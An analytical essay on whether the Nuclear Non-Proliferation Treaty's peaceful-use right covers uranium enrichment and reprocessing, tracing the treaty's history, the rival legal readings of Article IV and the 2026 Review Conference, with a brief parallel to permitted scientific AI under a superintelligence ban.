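# Peaceful-use rights in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a route to weapons capability, and the parallel with permitted scientific AI

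## The treaty's exchange and the technology it shares

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It has 191 member states, according to The Straits Times' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* The treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The others, the non-nuclear-weapon states, have promised not to acquire such weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, under international inspection, and commits its members to facilitate trade and scientific exchange for those purposes. It does not oblige any country to hand over a particular technology. Some civilian nuclear technology can also make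 the material for bombs.

### One technology, two uses

Nuclear reactors and fission bombs use the same process. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Reactor operators hold this chain reaction at a steady rate and use the heat to make electricity, while in a bomb it grows uncontrollably in a fraction of a second. Few materials can sustain the reaction. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) defines "fissile" materials as those that can sustain it with slowed-down neutrons, which most power reactors use, and states that every fissile material is also a nuclear explosive.

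Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the materials that matter most for weapons, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Less than one percent is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with a different nuclear mass) that keeps the chain reaction going. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons.

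Inside a working reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the used fuel among intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing extracts it chemically. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, this is easier than enrichment because it separates different elements rather than isotopes of the same element, though the radiation calls for heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment. Reprocessing had military uses before it had civilian ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) recounts that the United States developed it for its wartime bomb programme and used some of the plutonium at Nagasaki.

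Making fissile material is also the hardest part of making a weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment, formerly a research arm of the US Congress, divided the work into three basic stages and ranked this one as the most difficult. In *Fissile materials*, Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues call access to such material the main technical barrier. A country with a civilian enrichment or reprocessing plant has therefore already overcome much of the difficulty of building a bomb. A power reactor alone is less help. But the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a critic of lenient nuclear trade, points out that the common light-water reactor uses lightly enriched uranium and produces spent fuel containing plutonium, both of which are useful to a bomb-maker with an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

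A nuclear weapon requires only a small amount of nuclear material. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plan around a "significant quantity", the amount of material for which they cannot rule out the possibility of making one weapon. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

### How sharing became policy

In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to propose, among other things, how to eliminate atomic weapons. To help form the US government's position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants: David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority; J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos; and three industrial executives. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*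 (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants started with the prevailing idea, which was to outlaw the bomb, let each nation develop atomic energy, and send in inspectors. After seven weeks they had unanimously abandoned it. They wrote that peaceful and military development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". An inspector at a nationally owned plant would see much the same equipment whether the owner intended to generate electricity or build weapons.

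Inspection on those terms would take a great many people. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant. The inspectors would have to check individual workers as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, spent their time. They would also have to know the technology as well as the operators did, or they would miss any factory that ran on a principle new to them. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want a job looking for bad faith. They also expected national rivalry to defeat even good inspectors, since a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to cheat first.

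They still called inspection a vital part of any system, but argued that it could not be enough on its own while national governments owned the plants that make fissionable material.

They therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the enrichment plants, the plutonium-producing reactors and the research on atomic explosives. Nations could carry out other nuclear activities under licence. This plan would make violations easier to prove. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner claims to want the uranium for. If every nation may mine for peaceful purposes, as the NPT later allowed, an inspector has to show that a lawful mine serves an unlawful end, which is much harder.

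Barnard and colleagues classed as safe the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science, small research reactors and, with more hesitation, power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, which is mixed with another isotope that spoils it for bombs. They estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons. The safe activities still depended on the dangerous ones, because the fuel had to come from plants that only the Authority could run. For every kilowatt from a safe reactor, about one more would come from a dangerous one. They also warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to redraw it would deserve no confidence.

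Within weeks, on 9 April 1946, the US government issued a clarification about denaturing in the names of twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). The scientists explained that in some cases a denaturant would only make a weapon less effective, and that a state could remove the denaturant with a smaller version of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Building such a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years. It would be unwise for others to count on even one year unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plant already existed. The safety of the permitted fuel therefore depended on what else its owner had built, as the safety of reactor fuel does today.

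Bernard Baruch took an American plan along these lines to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to Herrera and Credi's *Nuclear Weapons 2* (2025), the proposal for international ownership failed because neither government would go first. The United States would keep its monopoly on atomic secrets until controls were working, including checks on Soviet territory. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union with a plan to ban the weapons first and destroy the existing ones within three months, with no means of verification.

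By 1953 secrecy had failed too. Britain and the Soviet Union both had the bomb. In *Atoms for Peace*, his address to the UN General Assembly that December, Eisenhower (1953) said that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually have the knowledge to build it. He proposed that the leading nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissionable material from their own stockpiles to a new international agency, which would guard the material and allocate it for medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity in places that lacked it. The contributions would also slightly reduce the material available for bombs.

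Eisenhower counted it a "great virtue" that the work could begin without the quarrels that came with any attempt at "world-wide inspection and control". His view was understandable after 1946, but it reversed the order the consultants had proposed. They had wanted the dangerous plants in international hands before nations built up their own atomic industries, whereas the speech put sharing first and left open how anyone would monitor the material once a country had received it.

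The IAEA grew out of that proposal. States agreed its charter, the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (United Nations, 1957), in October 1956, and it came into force the following July. Under Article II, the Agency is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it is able, that its help does not further any military purpose. Under the Statute, the IAEA arranges supplies of material and equipment, encourages the training of nuclear scientists, and applies safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection meant to detect a diversion of nuclear material.

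One organisation therefore both promotes and polices the technology. The consultants of 1946 might have approved of this combination, since they wanted inspectors who also did development work and so understood what they were inspecting. But the IAEA lacks the ownership they had also proposed. Its Statute also let it inspect only the projects it had assisted and whatever else governments asked it to cover. A country that built a reactor without the Agency's help and did not request inspections had no obligation under the Statute to accept them.

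### What the parties exchange

The NPT closed most of that gap. In 1958, Ireland first pressed the General Assembly to act against the spread of nuclear weapons. Formal negotiations began in 1965 in a committee of eighteen nations. That year the Assembly set principles for the treaty, including an acceptable balance of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly submitted the final draft in March 1968.

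Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), prohibits nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone, or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Article IX defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Article II prohibits non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring such weapons or devices, or seeking help in making them. Both articles concern finished devices and their manufacture, and neither mentions enrichment, reprocessing, plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

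Article III provides a check on peaceful use by requiring each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, which goes far beyond what the Agency's Statute required. No party may export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply to the material. Inspectors must also avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty under the article to accept safeguards. The IAEA inspects selected facilities there under voluntary agreements, as Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports.

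Article IV sets out what the non-nuclear-weapon states receive in return. It recognizes the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II. It also commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Governments have argued since the negotiations about whether the right covers enrichment and reprocessing.

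The benefits are real. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026), who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, reports that the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. That is about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership can explain. Six countries had nuclear power in 1968, and 31 have it now. Far more use radiation to treat cancer or sterilise insect pests, and those uses do not bring a country close to building a bomb.

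Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states low-priced access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which are detonations for civilian purposes such as digging canals. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

Article X lets a party leave the treaty if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state what those events are. No article obliges it to hand back the reactors, plants or training it acquired as a member.

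The treaty is also hard to amend. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it. Barnard and colleagues had wanted an agency that could keep moving the boundary between safe and dangerous activities as the technology changed. In practice, the NPT's members can adapt their treaty only by reinterpreting it, which they have done.

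India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and the IAEA safeguards only particular facilities and materials in these countries. India and Pakistan have built nuclear weapons, and The Straits Times describes Israel as widely assumed to have an arsenal that it neither confirms nor denies. Before India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, it had promised, in agreements with Canada and the United States, to use their nuclear supplies peacefully. Because it was outside the treaty, it had no duties under Article II and no rights under Article IV. North Korea, by contrast, signed the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and has since tested several nuclear weapons.

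Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, thinks the treaty's exchange is inconsistent on the prevailing interpretation, and describes the treaty so read as "a set of nuclear bargains at war with one another". He cites President George W. Bush, who complained in 2004 of a "loophole" that let states acquire nearly everything they needed for a weapon. Goodman reads the text more favourably, taking the right to peaceful use to cover only programmes that respect the treaty's prohibitions and safeguards, so that a state that works in secret or diverts material loses the right's protection.

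That answer is fair when a state cheats, but it helps less with a state that obeys every rule for twenty years, trains its engineers, builds an enrichment plant under inspection and then gives three months' notice of withdrawal from the treaty. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across cognitive tasks, could meet the same difficulty if it permitted AI for science, medicine and engineering, because the permitted work would also need skilled people and large computers. In both fields, the question is when a right to use a technology for beneficial purposes also supplies the means to use it for forbidden ones.

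## What the "inalienable right" in Article IV covers

Governments seeking an enrichment plant and governments trying to stop them both cite Article IV. Neither of its two paragraphs mentions enrichment or reprocessing, so both sides have to argue from a few general phrases and what the drafters said about them.

### The text, phrase by phrase

Article IV opens with the words "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" the right. This is a savings clause, which keeps a treaty's other obligations from removing a right that states already have. Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation to the treaty's 2000 Review Conference, notes in the Arms Control Association's *Misinterpreting the NPT* that many multilateral agreements contain one. The NPT therefore does not grant the right to nuclear energy but, as Goodman explains, recognises it as part of each state's sovereign right to use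 its natural resources. The clause governs only how the NPT may be interpreted, however. The Security Council's power to impose sanctions comes from the UN Charter, which is older than the NPT, and an exporter's power to refuse a sale comes from its own national law.

An "inalienable" right is ordinarily one that its holder cannot lose or give away. Article IV attaches conditions to the right, so the word cannot mean that a state may exercise it however it likes. Two delegates to the negotiations, both quoted in Robert Zarate's chapter of Sokolski's collection, made this distinction about peaceful nuclear explosions. In their view, a country could keep its right to conduct them even though the treaty stopped it from doing so by itself. In January 1968 Mieczyslaw Blusztajn of Poland said that every country's right to conduct the explosions was "not at stake", only the procedure and the conditions.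 Kroum Christov of Bulgaria denied that a ban on making the devices infringed any right.

The right covers "research, production and use" of nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes", a phrase the treaty does not define. It clearly includes a hospital's radiation source and excludes weapons. Articles I and II also exclude every other nuclear explosive, even one intended for digging a canal. An enrichment plant can serve peaceful purposes or a weapons program, and Article IV provides no test for telling which.

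"Without discrimination" has been read in two ways. Iran and other developing countries use it against suppliers who sell certain equipment to some countries but not others. Zarate connects it with the treaty's preamble, which says the *benefits* of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. He cites William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who introduced the first version of the article in August 1967 and called its paragraphs "specific elaborations" of that principle. On Zarate's reading, a supplier could refuse to sell a country an enrichment plant as long as the country could buy enriched fuel. The preamble supports this reading, but Article IV concerns a right to *develop* nuclear energy, which is something a country does for itself, and buying someone else's fuel does not obviously satisfy that right.

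States must also exercise the right "in conformity with articles I and II", which prohibit spreading and acquiring nuclear explosives. The drafters did not list Article III, on safeguards, but Zarate argues that the condition implies it, because safeguards exist to verify the promises in the other articles. The parties have since accepted this position. The final document of the 2000 Review Conference and a 2006 summit declaration by the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, both refer to conformity with Articles I, II and III. Wulf regards the final documents of review conferences as political commitments rather than law. But since their own leaders have endorsed the condition, non-aligned governments can hardly argue that a country may refuse inspection and keep the right.

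Paragraph 2 gives all parties a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" and a duty to facilitate it. Parties able to do so "shall also co-operate" in developing peaceful applications, with consideration for the needs of poorer regions. Goodman counts both duties as real but loose obligations. Wulf points out that "facilitate" is far weaker than "shall". Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*, his statement to that year's Review Conference as a US official, took "fullest possible" to acknowledge that cooperation may have limits. A government that refused all nuclear cooperation would probably breach the paragraph, but one that sold reactors and fuel without enrichment equipment probably would not.

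### Why the article names neither enrichment nor reprocessing

The nuclear powers' original drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Articles IV and VI came later, once states without nuclear weapons had joined the negotiations. Goodman reports that several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out a duty on suppliers to provide fuel and a right to the technology of the nuclear fuel cycle, the industrial steps that include enrichment and reprocessing. The negotiators adopted none of these amendments. The United States also made clear that paragraph 2 of Article IV would not override its existing laws, intellectual property rights or export controls, or compel anyone to supply anything.

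Other delegates wanted a stricter treaty. Zarate quotes Britain's Sir Michael Wright, who argued in 1962 that fissile material is the only thing found in every nuclear weapon and in no other weapon, so any serious control had to concentrate on it. In February 1966 Alva Myrdal of Sweden compared the route to a weapon to a ladder with many rungs and asked which rung the treaty should block. She warned that prohibiting only the final act of manufacture would come late. A month later the Burmese delegate, U Maung Maung Gyi, answered that the production of fissionable material was the first essential step and an important dividing line.

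Zarate takes these speeches as evidence that the negotiators regarded making fuel as a possible part of manufacturing a weapon. The speeches show that the committee understood the danger, but they are better evidence of a proposal that failed than of what the parties agreed. All three delegates spoke before Foster presented the first version of Article IV, and the treaty that emerged prohibits the "manufacture" of explosive devices, the late stage Myrdal had warned about.

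Foster explained at the time what the text allowed, in US Senate testimony reproduced in the physicist James Acton's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008). He said that building a prototype explosive, or components useful only in one, would count as manufacture. He also listed activities that the United States would not regard as violations in themselves if they were under safeguards, including uranium enrichment, stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme, running power reactors on plutonium, and research on the properties of metallic plutonium.

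According to Goodman, the United States had given other governments the same assurance about enrichment during the negotiations. He considers such statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee, drafted the text together and jointly decided how to answer amendments. Acton is more cautious and thinks one paragraph of testimony hardly settles the matter. Even so, the testimony makes it hard to argue that governments in 1968 believed they were giving up enrichment.

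The drafters deliberately left uranium enrichment out of the treaty. Because no article banned it or required suppliers to sell the equipment for it, both suppliers and countries that might one day want to enrich could sign.

### The whole fuel cycle as of right

Iran's working paper for the 2026 review cycle, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), sets out the broadest reading in full. Iran argues that because Article IV preserves a right to peaceful nuclear energy and lists no excluded technologies, the right covers all peaceful nuclear activities, including enrichment and reprocessing. It also argues that export controls violate the treaty when they withhold "sensitive" equipment from a country with a comprehensive IAEA safeguards agreement, since the parties must facilitate the fullest possible exchange. For support, Iran cites the final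 documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 Review Conferences, which called for respect for each country's fuel-cycle choices, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which has repeatedly affirmed a right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle".

The legal scholar Daniel Joyner's theory of the whole treaty supports much of this. In *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011), which Wulf reviewed, he argues that the NPT would never have come about without Articles IV and VI, because states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for those articles. He concludes that peaceful use, non-proliferation and disarmament are three presumptively equal pillars of a contract. On that view, nobody may interpret the peaceful-use right narrowly merely to serve non-proliferation, and Joyner objects when suppliers make their exports conditional on a promise to forgo enrichment.

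Wulf rejects the premise that non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament are equal, because the treaty's title mentions only non-proliferation, its prohibitions are worded much more firmly than Articles IV and VI, and Article IV requires peaceful use to conform to Articles I and II. He also denies that states without nuclear weapons accepted non-proliferation as a favour to the nuclear powers, since they wanted assurance about their own neighbours. He recalls a West African official who supported making the treaty permanent. The official's country was not worried about its neighbours' nuclear ambitions at the time, but he could not tell whether that would still be true in 25 years.

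Wulf's best evidence is the parties' conduct, since under the law of treaties their later practice can help establish what a text means. US law attached conditions to nuclear exports before the NPT existed. In 1978 the United States added the requirement that a buyer accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main association of nuclear exporters, adopted a similar rule in 1992. The parties knew this when they made the treaty permanent in 1995. When Wulf was writing, 41 of the group's members were non-nuclear-weapon states and five were nuclear-weapon states, so the nuclear powers were not simply imposing the conditions on everyone else.

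This answers the claim that suppliers owe other countries enrichment technology, but not the claim that a country may develop the technology itself, which Foster's testimony supports. Iran's paper combines the two claims. Iran also asks the parties to affirm that no country should face limits on its rights "based on allegations of non-compliance". That is reasonable if the allegation is baseless, but Iran does not explain who could make a finding of non-compliance that would justify limits.

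### A conditional right that names no technology

The US government has usually taken a middle position, which Ford set out in 2005. On this view, a country has the right only if it complies with Articles I, II and III, and the treaty does not settle whether a compliant country has a right to the full fuel cycle. Under paragraph 2, suppliers can choose what to sell and to whom, and no country has a right to receive any particular technology, especially one with a significant proliferation risk. A country that violates the treaty's prohibitions cannot use Article IV as a defence against sanctions or a refusal to trade.

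Goodman holds a similar view but is more willing to say what a compliant country may do. In his account, the NPT generally permits enrichment and reprocessing as long as a country does not use them to make weapons. Activities under safeguards are presumed peaceful, though a violation can overturn that presumption. He also thinks there is little empirical evidence that export controls have infringed developing countries' rights. Ford reported that the United States had 21 agreements allowing it to export reactors and fuel to 45 NPT parties.

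This position has critics on both sides. Iran objects that it makes the right depend on the opinion of the countries that own the technology, since they decide whether a customer is complying before they sell. Sokolski considers it too lenient because other governments have no legal objection until a country breaks a rule, and by then the enrichment plant may already be running.

### No right to what inspectors cannot safeguard

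Zarate and Sokolski try to close that gap by arguing that the right does not extend to activities that inspectors cannot effectively safeguard. Ford, no longer speaking for the government, defends a similar view in his own chapter of Sokolski's collection, calling it "safeguardability". He may have held it earlier. Sokolski told a congressional hearing in 2006 that Ford had tried and failed to get a stronger statement cleared for the 2005 conference, probably including a denial that countries have a per se right even to develop enrichment at home.

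The argument starts from Article III, which requires safeguards "with a view to preventing" the diversion of nuclear energy to weapons. Safeguards can help prevent a diversion only if they reveal it early enough for other governments to act. Sokolski contends that this is impossible for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, because a country could turn them into a bomb too quickly. He also contends that the IAEA loses track of enough material for many bombs each year, even at declared fuel-making plants. On this view, the treaty does not protect an activity as peaceful if inspectors cannot safeguard it.

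The economic part of the argument comes from the preamble's promise of benefits. Sokolski reasons that an activity that loses money and brings a country close to a bomb is not a benefit the treaty has to protect. Zarate cites Article V as a precedent. It withheld peaceful nuclear explosives from non-nuclear-weapon states but offered them the benefits through a service, and he thinks governments could treat enrichment the same way by providing fuel. He builds on a 1993 legal memorandum by Eldon Greenberg, which combined these considerations into a test. Greenberg would presume that an activity is for weapons if the proliferation risk is great, there is no reasonable civilian justification and nobody can be certain that safeguards would work.

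Foster's testimony is a serious problem for this reading, since he told the Senate that safeguarded enrichment and even stockpiles of fissionable material were compatible with Article II. The treaty's handling of peaceful explosives is also evidence against it. The drafters withheld that technology, despite its civilian use, by adding "or other nuclear explosive devices" to Articles I and II, so they could have prohibited enrichment explicitly too, but did not. The treaty also does not require a nuclear programme to make a profit.

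State practice, which Wulf used against Joyner, also counts here. Sokolski acknowledges that Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Africa, Brazil, Iran and the United States take the broader view of what the right protects. Ford claims only that his interpretation is better, and concedes that both interpretations "may be 'legally available'".

The conditional reading fits the text and the drafting record best. The NPT allows a country that otherwise complies with it to enrich uranium under safeguards, but no other country has a duty to help. Sokolski and his colleagues have a good case for changing this rule because it is dangerous, but the drafting record does not suggest that the treaty already contained the rule they favor.

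### A stockpile that no reactor needs

The differences matter most when a country has declared every nuclear site and inspectors have accounted for all its material. Suppose such a country has one power reactor, which uses uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and buys the fuel abroad. It still enriches uranium to 60 percent and stores it. About 42 kg of that uranium would contain 25 kg of uranium-235, which is a significant quantity.

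On Iran's reading, the country is within its rights because its material is under safeguards, none of it is missing, and the government can name a peaceful use, such as a research reactor it hopes to build. On Zarate's and Sokolski's reading, it has no right to the stockpile because the material is too close to a weapon for inspectors to give timely warning. Their reading is attractive mainly because it can be applied without finding out what the government intends.

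The conditional reading requires a judgement about purpose. Under what Acton calls the Foster criteria, facts showing that an activity's purpose is to acquire a nuclear explosive tend to show a violation. Safeguards help to allay suspicion but do not prove that the purpose is peaceful. Ford's examples of such facts include undeclared facilities, front companies and forged paperwork, security beyond what a civilian site needs, repeated safeguards violations, and systematic deception of the IAEA. An open country shows none of these signs, but the stockpile fits the last sign on Ford's list, a programme with "little coherence for peaceful purposes but great coherence for weapons purposes".

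Acton believes it is impossible in practice to determine whether a country's intent is peaceful. He is right if determining intent means discovering what its leaders have privately decided, because they may not have decided anything. A government that is hedging, or deliberately keeping the ability to build a weapon so that the choice stays open, has no settled plan for a spy or an inspector to uncover.

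Ford's last sign and Greenberg's presumption involve the easier question of whether the programme makes sense as a civilian one. Analysts can compare the amount and enrichment level of the uranium with the needs of the reactors meant to use it. They can also check whether the country has ordered those reactors and whether it could buy the fuel more cheaply. In this limited sense, outsiders can judge from a country's conduct whether the purpose is peaceful, much as a court infers intent.

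They will sometimes be wrong. A country may enrich more than it needs out of national pride, bad planning or fear that foreign suppliers will cut it off. The opposite error is more worrying. The test catches a programme that is badly disguised or not disguised at all, but it misses one with a good civilian reason for everything it builds. A country with twenty power reactors can justify a large enrichment plant, so the comparison will reveal nothing suspicious even though the plant could make material for many bombs.

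The NPT also does not create a court to apply such a test. The IAEA's Board of Governors can find that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, and the Security Council can impose sanctions. But a country does not break its safeguards agreement just by making too much enriched uranium in full view of the inspectors.

Iran is the closest real example, though an imperfect one. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) says Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons-grade levels while insisting its programme is purely civilian. But Iran also carried out undeclared nuclear activities, as the IAEA confirmed in 2003, and it has not let inspectors into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025. Governments can therefore accuse it of violations without deciding whether a fully compliant country could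 have enriched as much.

### Fuel banks and promises not to enrich

Since the parties cannot agree on what the right covers, suppliers have tried to persuade countries not to exercise it. In 2004 President Bush proposed that suppliers sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries that already had full-scale, working plants. Countries that gave up the technology would get reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable cost. Ford told the 2005 conference that more than 170 parties had already decided that the technology was costly and unnecessary, and that compliant countries would face "no real or imagined discrimination".

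Many governments disagreed. The proposal would have permanently divided countries that had plants in 2004 from those that did not, and some governments suspected an attempt to take away their rights, as Goodman recounts. Sokolski names Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina among those unwilling to give up fuel-making. Australia and Canada are large uranium exporters that nobody seriously suspected of planning a bomb. Their refusal makes it harder to treat a country's insistence on the right as evidence of bad intentions.

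A fuel bank stores low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power reactors but not for weapons, and sells it to countries whose normal supply has failed for political reasons. The United States supported the idea of a bank under the IAEA as a supplier of last resort. The IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan received its first uranium in 2019 and can hold 90 tonnes, roughly enough for one large power reactor. A bank weakens the argument that a country needs its own enrichment plant for security of supply. It is of little use to a government that wants the plant for the capability itself, or that objects in principle to depending on foreigners.

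Suppliers can also write the renunciation into a contract. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates bound itself not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory. It has since opened four power reactors. In return, the United States promised the Emirates terms no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If the United States agrees to let one of those states enrich, the Emirates can ask to renegotiate.

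This agreement fits poorly with two of the readings. Iran's working paper treats any proposal to restrict the right to a full fuel cycle as a breach of Article IV, but the NPT does not stop a country from promising not to use a right it has. On Zarate's reading, if inspectors cannot safeguard enrichment, the Emirates had no right to give up and the promise should have been largely unnecessary. The two governments negotiated over it as though the NPT had left the choice open.

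The United States has not insisted on the same promise everywhere. In November 2025 it announced with Saudi Arabia that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. The Saudi government had for years declined to rule out enrichment. That month, in a joint fact sheet with South Korea, the United States also declared its support for a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there, both of which it had long discouraged. Under their 2015 agreement, South Korea needs American consent before it can enrich uranium that the United States has supplied. Article IV does not prevent a supplier from treating an ally more generously than other buyers. But every such exception gives Iran a better argument that the suppliers discriminate, and makes it harder to persuade the next customer to accept the 2009 terms.

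### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 agenda assigned the peaceful-use right to the third of three main committees (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The conference decides by consensus, which MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* says effectively gives every state a veto.

Goodman had advised delegates beforehand not to debate the scope of the right. He wrote that such debates were "both bitter and pointless" because consensus was possible only on wording that cited the NPT without elaborating on it. He recommended that they concentrate on practical help for developing countries. He also expected Iran to argue that the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025 had infringed its right under Article IV.

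The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The main cause was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats who were there, that the US delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks.

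The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had looked for a neutral way to address the attacks. His first draft noted the "grave concerns" that states had expressed about the attacks on Iran. *Into the Final Week* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that after the US objected, he replaced this with a general appeal not to attack nuclear facilities. A version of that appeal remained in the last draft.

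Viet's treatment of Iran's own conduct became shorter and blunter. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that between the second and third revisions he cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45, removed a passage supporting a diplomatic solution, and added that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The added sentence largely repeats what Iran had already promised under Article II and does not mention enrichment. Even so, it remained in brackets in the final draft, which suggests that delegations had not agreed on it. At the closing meeting, the US representative in effect applied the coherence test, saying that Iran had stockpiled uranium enriched "to levels with no civilian purpose". Iran's representative answered that his country "obviously had no nuclear activity" when the United States and Israel attacked it again in February 2026.

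Viet chose not to put the document to the conference. The United States then proposed adopting at least the paragraphs on improving future reviews, but this failed too. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says Russia, China and Iran blocked a procedural agreement, and suggests that disputes over North Korea or Ukraine might have made the conference fail even without Iran.

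The failure did not change any country's legal rights. The last draft had a section on peaceful uses, but in Wulf's view it would have been only a political commitment even if every delegation had accepted it. The most recent final document the parties have agreed is still the one from 2010, which calls for each country's fuel-cycle choices to be respected. Iran quotes that call in its own favour. The parties' next chance to replace the document is at the 2031 conference.

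## Latent capability: how far a civilian programme carries a state

A country has latent capability if it has the material, facilities and skills to build a nuclear weapon, whether or not it intends to. Hedging means keeping that capability on purpose. If two countries ran identical enrichment plants, one to sell reactor fuel and the other to have the option of a bomb, only the second would be hedging. A country has a weapons programme once its government has chosen to pursue a bomb and people are working on the device or making material for it.

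Owning reactors does not by itself give a country much latent capability. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could not use the plutonium in its reactors' spent fuel without building a reprocessing plant, which it has promised not to do.

In his memorandum in Sokolski's collection, Greenberg used "latent proliferation" to describe the case of a country that does not want weapons today but accumulates enough separated plutonium to make them quickly in a later crisis. He worried that intentions can change faster than stockpiles. The IAEA also plans its inspections without judging a government's intentions. Its analysts map the country's "acquisition paths", the technically plausible sequences of steps to one significant quantity of bomb-ready metal.

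### Material, plants, people and organisations

Latent capability has several parts, and a country can have some without the others. Nuclear material is the easiest to check, because inspectors can weigh and seal it.

Plants are harder to judge, because a list of them does not show whether a country has mastered the technology. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”* (2020) discusses a dataset by the political scientists Fuhrmann and Tkach, who found that 31 countries had an enrichment or reprocessing facility at some time between 1939 and 2012. They counted a country even if it had only one small experimental facility. Iraq and Libya are both on the list, and both failed to build a bomb. They had some equipment but had not mastered the technology, which takes an organisation that can keep thousands of machines running, buy the right parts and notice its own mistakes.

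Civilian programmes also train people. In the 1970s Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, pointed out that two decades of Atoms for Peace had spread well-equipped, well-staffed nuclear laboratories around the world. By 1974 the United States alone had trained 1,100 Indian nuclear physicists and engineers, and the shah of Iran planned to have 10,000 specialists trained.

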